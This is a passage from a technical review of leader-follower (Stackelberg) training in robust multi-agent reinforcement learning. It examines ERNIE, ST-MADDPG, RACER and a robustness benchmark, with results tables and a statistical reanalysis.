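A one-parameter policy shows what the extra term does. Let the output be θo, let D be half the squared difference, and limit δ to 0.2. The worst attack is then δ = 0.2, and at θ = 1 the gradient of the worst-case penalty is 0.04. Suppose the search takes one step of size 0.5 from δ = 0.1 and reaches 0.15. With δ held fixed there, the gradient is 0.0225. Differentiating through the step adds 0.015, because the search moves δ further when the policy is more sensitive. The total is 0.0375, which is much closer to the correct value of 0.04.

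If the search had reached the worst attack, the extra term would have been zero, because the penalty makes this part of the game zero-sum and the envelope theorem applies as before. The Stackelberg version therefore compensates for an unfinished search, and running more attack steps is an alternative. Unrolling also creates a risk that the policy learns to make the search fail, which lowers its penalty. It can do this by becoming flat around the points where searches begin while staying sensitive further away.

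The paper attributes the ordinary version's instability to small changes in the attack causing large changes in the policy, and argues that anticipation makes the problem smoother. Its ablation is the cleanest test of anticipation among the three systems, because the attack's goal and limits stay the same. The four agents were trained on a two-by-two grid of junctions, then tested under changed conditions or on larger grids filled with copies of them. ERNIE adds its penalty to the multi-agent algorithms COMA and QCOMBO. Rewards closer to zero are better.

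| Test | Stackelberg attack | Ordinary attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMA, training conditions | −78.4 | −83.1 | −94.0 |
| COMA, observation noise 0.1 | −86.4 | −84.7 | −108.1 |
| COMA, observation noise 1.0 | −102.5 | −101.4 | −113.2 |
| COMA, changed car speed | −91.7 | −91.7 | −108.5 |
| COMA, 4×4 grid | −394.1 | −369.4 | −384.2 |
| COMA, 6×6 grid | −337.3 | −319.2 | −330.6 |
| QCOMBO, 4×4 grid | −217.2 | −221.2 | −401.6 |
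| QCOMBO, 6×6 grid | −152.6 | −213.2 | −320.7 |

Training against either version of the attack helped in most rows of the table. Anticipating the attack, as the Stackelberg version does, clearly helped in only two, COMA under training conditions and QCOMBO on the largest grid. With COMA on the larger grids, the Stackelberg version did worse than training with no attack. It did better than the ordinary attack in the paper's further plots of two traffic conditions, with ten initialisations each, and as well or better in a set of simple games with moving particles.

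The claim of stability depends more on the spread between runs than on the average. The Stackelberg version had the smaller standard deviation in six of the eight rows. With five runs per method, the ratio of standard deviations must exceed about 3.1 to be significant. Only QCOMBO on the 6×6 grid (3.9 against 14.0) and COMA on the 4×4 grid (1.3 against 6.0) pass that threshold, and with COMA the Stackelberg agents were consistently worse. The evidence for steadier training is therefore somewhat better than the evidence for higher rewards.

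### ST-MADDPG and a leader's advantage in a zero-sum game

ST-MADDPG changes only the leader's update in MADDPG, whose agents share a critic. The leader follows the implicit gradient, computed with a damped inverse, (H + λI)⁻¹, while the follower keeps its ordinary gradient. All the games are zero-sum, and the designer can make either player the leader.

In the simplest task, a spring joins two carts, each of which balances a pole. A cart whose pole has fallen loses a point per time step until the other pole falls too, so each cart tries to pull the other off balance. Four training runs per method produced four pairs of players, and each first player played 20 games against each of the four second players. Under MADDPG, the first player's average score was 50, and its scores in individual games ranged from −877 to 920. When the first player was trained as the leader, it learned to drag the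 follower out of the frame. Its average score rose to 135, and the follower never won by more than 87 points.

The experiment then limited the first player to 30% of the other's maximum force. Under MADDPG, this player did much worse than its opponent. When it trained as leader, the average score was close to even, at 4.6.

Moving first can't raise a player's value in a zero-sum game, and Başar and Olsder's proposition, which the paper cites, allows only equality there. The advantage must therefore come from the learning process. For example, the leader may improve faster than an opponent that uses a plain gradient, or the follower may be weaker. The two methods had separate tournaments, so no leader played against an opponent trained under MADDPG, and a score of 135 is compatible with either explanation.

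### The hopper result in detail

Of the three tasks, only the one-legged hopper has a protagonist and an adversary that disturbs it. Each method trained 20 hoppers. Each hopper played 10 games against its own adversary and 100 games under each level of random disturbance.

| Test | ST-MADDPG | MADDPG |
|---|---|---|
| Own adversary | 5,114 | 1,602 |
| No disturbance | 5,415 | 2,437 |
| Random forces up to 0.1 N | 5,463 | 2,424 |
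| Random forces up to 10 N | 4,928 | 1,991 |

Against its own adversary, the ST-MADDPG hopper earned 3.2 times as much. The paper reports this as a 319% improvement, but it is a gain of 219%. The gap is about 4.6 standard errors even if only the 20 hoppers per method count as independent, so it is too large to be luck. The random forces were the same for both methods, so weaker adversaries can't explain the whole difference.

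Much of the difference, however, reflects better performance overall rather than robustness, since the ST-MADDPG hoppers scored more than twice as high as the MADDPG hoppers even with no disturbance. Under random forces of up to 10 newtons, the ST-MADDPG hoppers kept 91% of their undisturbed score and the MADDPG hoppers kept 82%, a real but much smaller advantage. According to the paper's appendix, the adversary's force in training was at most 0.001 newtons, about the weight of a tenth of a gram. That seems too little to matter, yet the adversaries cut the MADDPG hoppers' score by about a third, so the unit may be wrong.

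The damping is also puzzling, because with λ at 5,000 the leader's update should be close to an ordinary gradient unless the follower's curvature is of a similar size. In the cart task, λ was 1. The experimenters chose both values by grid search, whereas plain MADDPG has no such setting to tune. They report no hopper results for other values of λ. A sweep would show whether the gain fades as λ grows, as it should if anticipation is the cause.

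Extra adversary updates with PPO gave the hopper a small gain that was not statistically significant. The PPO hoppers scored only about 500 in every condition, so they had barely learned the task, and the comparison could not have shown much. The extra updates did not save computation either. If one ordinary gradient counts as one unit, ten adversary updates and one hopper update take 11 units, while an implicit gradient and one adversary update take about 8.5. ST-MADDPG took only roughly twice as long to run as MADDPG, because simulation takes up most of the running time.

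### Swapping the leader in a fencing match

The third task does swap the roles. Two simulated seven-jointed robots each hold a sword. The attacker gains a point for each time step its sword is inside a target area, and loses 10 if the protector's sword touches it there. Attacking is risky, so an attacker can end up hardly attacking, and then neither robot learns much.

The experiment compared plain MADDPG with six Stackelberg settings, in which either the protector or the attacker led and λ was 50, 500 or 1,000. Each of the seven settings produced ten attackers, and each attacker played 100 games against a protector that followed hand-written rules.

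Most attackers were cautious in every setting. As the advantage in training shifted from protector to attacker, a few became more aggressive. The two best attackers had trained as leaders, one with λ = 500 and the other with λ = 50. They lured the protector into a position where its arm could move less freely, then struck. Other aggressive attackers did badly.

The five best attackers all came from the four settings in which the protector did not lead. Those settings produced 40 of the 70 attackers, so this would happen about 5% of the time even if the settings made no difference. The swap suggests that leading can help a player find a better strategy and that facing a leader can make this less likely, but the effect appears in the best few runs, not the typical one. Robust training still lacks an experiment in which the hopper's adversary leads. If that hopper did as well as the leading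 hopper, the benefit would more likely come from some side effect of the extra gradient term than from the protagonist's anticipation.

### Stability without a leader

More recent work has pursued the same goals in other ways. Wu and colleagues attribute the instability of RARL to adversaries that keep the protagonist in hopeless states and to critics whose estimates disagree. Their method, RACER, addresses both problems without changing the order of play.

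RACER gives the adversary the reward −(r + R(s)), where r is the protagonist's reward and R(s) is a risk score that rises, for instance, when a walker's torso drops below a set height. If an upright walker earns 0.8 with no risk and a fallen one earns 0.2 with a risk of 1, the adversary gets −0.8 when the walker is upright and −1.2 when it has fallen, so it gains nothing by keeping the walker on the ground. The risk score serves a similar purpose to the term for solvable tasks in RRL-Stack. It needs no oracle agent, but the designer must specify in advance which states are risky. The score also makes the game general-sum, so a protagonist that anticipated the adversary could reach a different solution, though Wu and colleagues do not try this.

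RACER's other change is a penalty on the squared gap between the predictions of SAC's two critics, relative to the size of the predictions. SAC uses the lower prediction to avoid overestimating returns. If the critics predict 100 and 60, the policy learns from 60, and an adversary that widens the gap makes the estimate more pessimistic. MAGICS and RACER thus both attribute part of the problem to the critic, which Stack-PG doesn't have.

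Wu and colleagues ran the worst-case test missing from the RRL-Stack experiments. They froze each trained protagonist and trained a new adversary against it. The table gives the average return over five seeds.

| Method | Walker-Run | Hopper-Stand | Cheetah-Run | Cartpole-Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RARL | 258 | 153 | 268 | 498 |
| MixedNE-LD | 233 | 135 | 227 | 238 |
| CAT | 229 | 144 | 193 | 301 |
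| QARL | 254 | 145 | 293 | 498 |
| RACER | 300 | 190 | 310 | 499 |

MixedNE-LD adds noise to the updates so that training can escape poor equilibria, CAT strengthens the adversary on a hand-made schedule, and QARL uses a bounded-rationality curriculum. None of the methods in the table is leader-follower. Against a fresh adversary, plain RARL came first or second among the four older methods in every task, so this simple baseline from 2017 remains hard to beat on that test. The comparison also includes SAC trained without an adversary, but its scores come from undisturbed runs and aren't comparable with the others.

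RACER has the highest average in all four tasks, but its lead over RARL is never more than about 1.6 standard errors. In all four tasks, robustness was higher with the penalty on critic disagreement than without it at weights of 0.0001 and 0.01, but lower at 0.001. A real effect of the weight is unlikely to rise, fall and rise again, which suggests that results from five seeds are still noisy. A test on the walker gives the clearest support for Wu and colleagues' diagnosis. Weakening attacks in risky states raised returns and reduced their variance, while strengthening them there badly destabilised training.

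### A wider benchmark and offline methods

In *RobustRLlib*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) put 17 robust reinforcement learning algorithms behind one interface and tested them under 273 combinations of disturbances, including disturbances to observations, actions, dynamics and timing. On average the robust methods did better than standard ones, but both got much worse as the disturbances grew. The kind of disturbance a method was designed for did not reliably predict where it did well. A leader-follower method tested mainly on the kind of disturbance it was designed for, as ERNIE was on noise and traffic changes, may therefore rank differently under other kinds.

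The benchmark's overview of methods includes RARL and domain randomisation, which trains on randomly varied physics with no adversary. It omits RRL-Stack, MAGICS, ERNIE and ST-MADDPG. It records whether a method uses an adversarial network, a learned model of the environment or disturbed training episodes, but not whether one player anticipates another, so it can't isolate the effect of the leader-follower order.

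Some of the offline methods in the library nevertheless share the order of play. Offline reinforcement learning has no simulator, so the program learns a model of the dynamics from a fixed set of recorded experience. In RAMBO, from 2022, this model is the adversary. Its predictions shift to lower the policy's return, but a requirement to fit the recorded data limits the shift. ROMB, from 2025, trains the policy on a maximin objective against the adverse predictions of an ensemble of models, so the policy is the outer player, as in a Stackelberg game with the protagonist as leader.

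One advantage of the offline setting for a Stackelberg update is that the model must fit the recorded data. This restrains the adversary without a hand-set force limit or an oracle agent, because a model that made the task impossible would usually contradict the recordings. Where recordings are sparse, the restraint is weak, and the model can predict disaster for any action the data don't cover. Training the same policy against the same ensemble twice, with and without the model's response in the policy's gradient, would test whether anticipating that response helps. Chen and colleagues found that online robust methods gained more over their standard counterparts than offline ones did, so the effect might be small and would need many training runs to detect.
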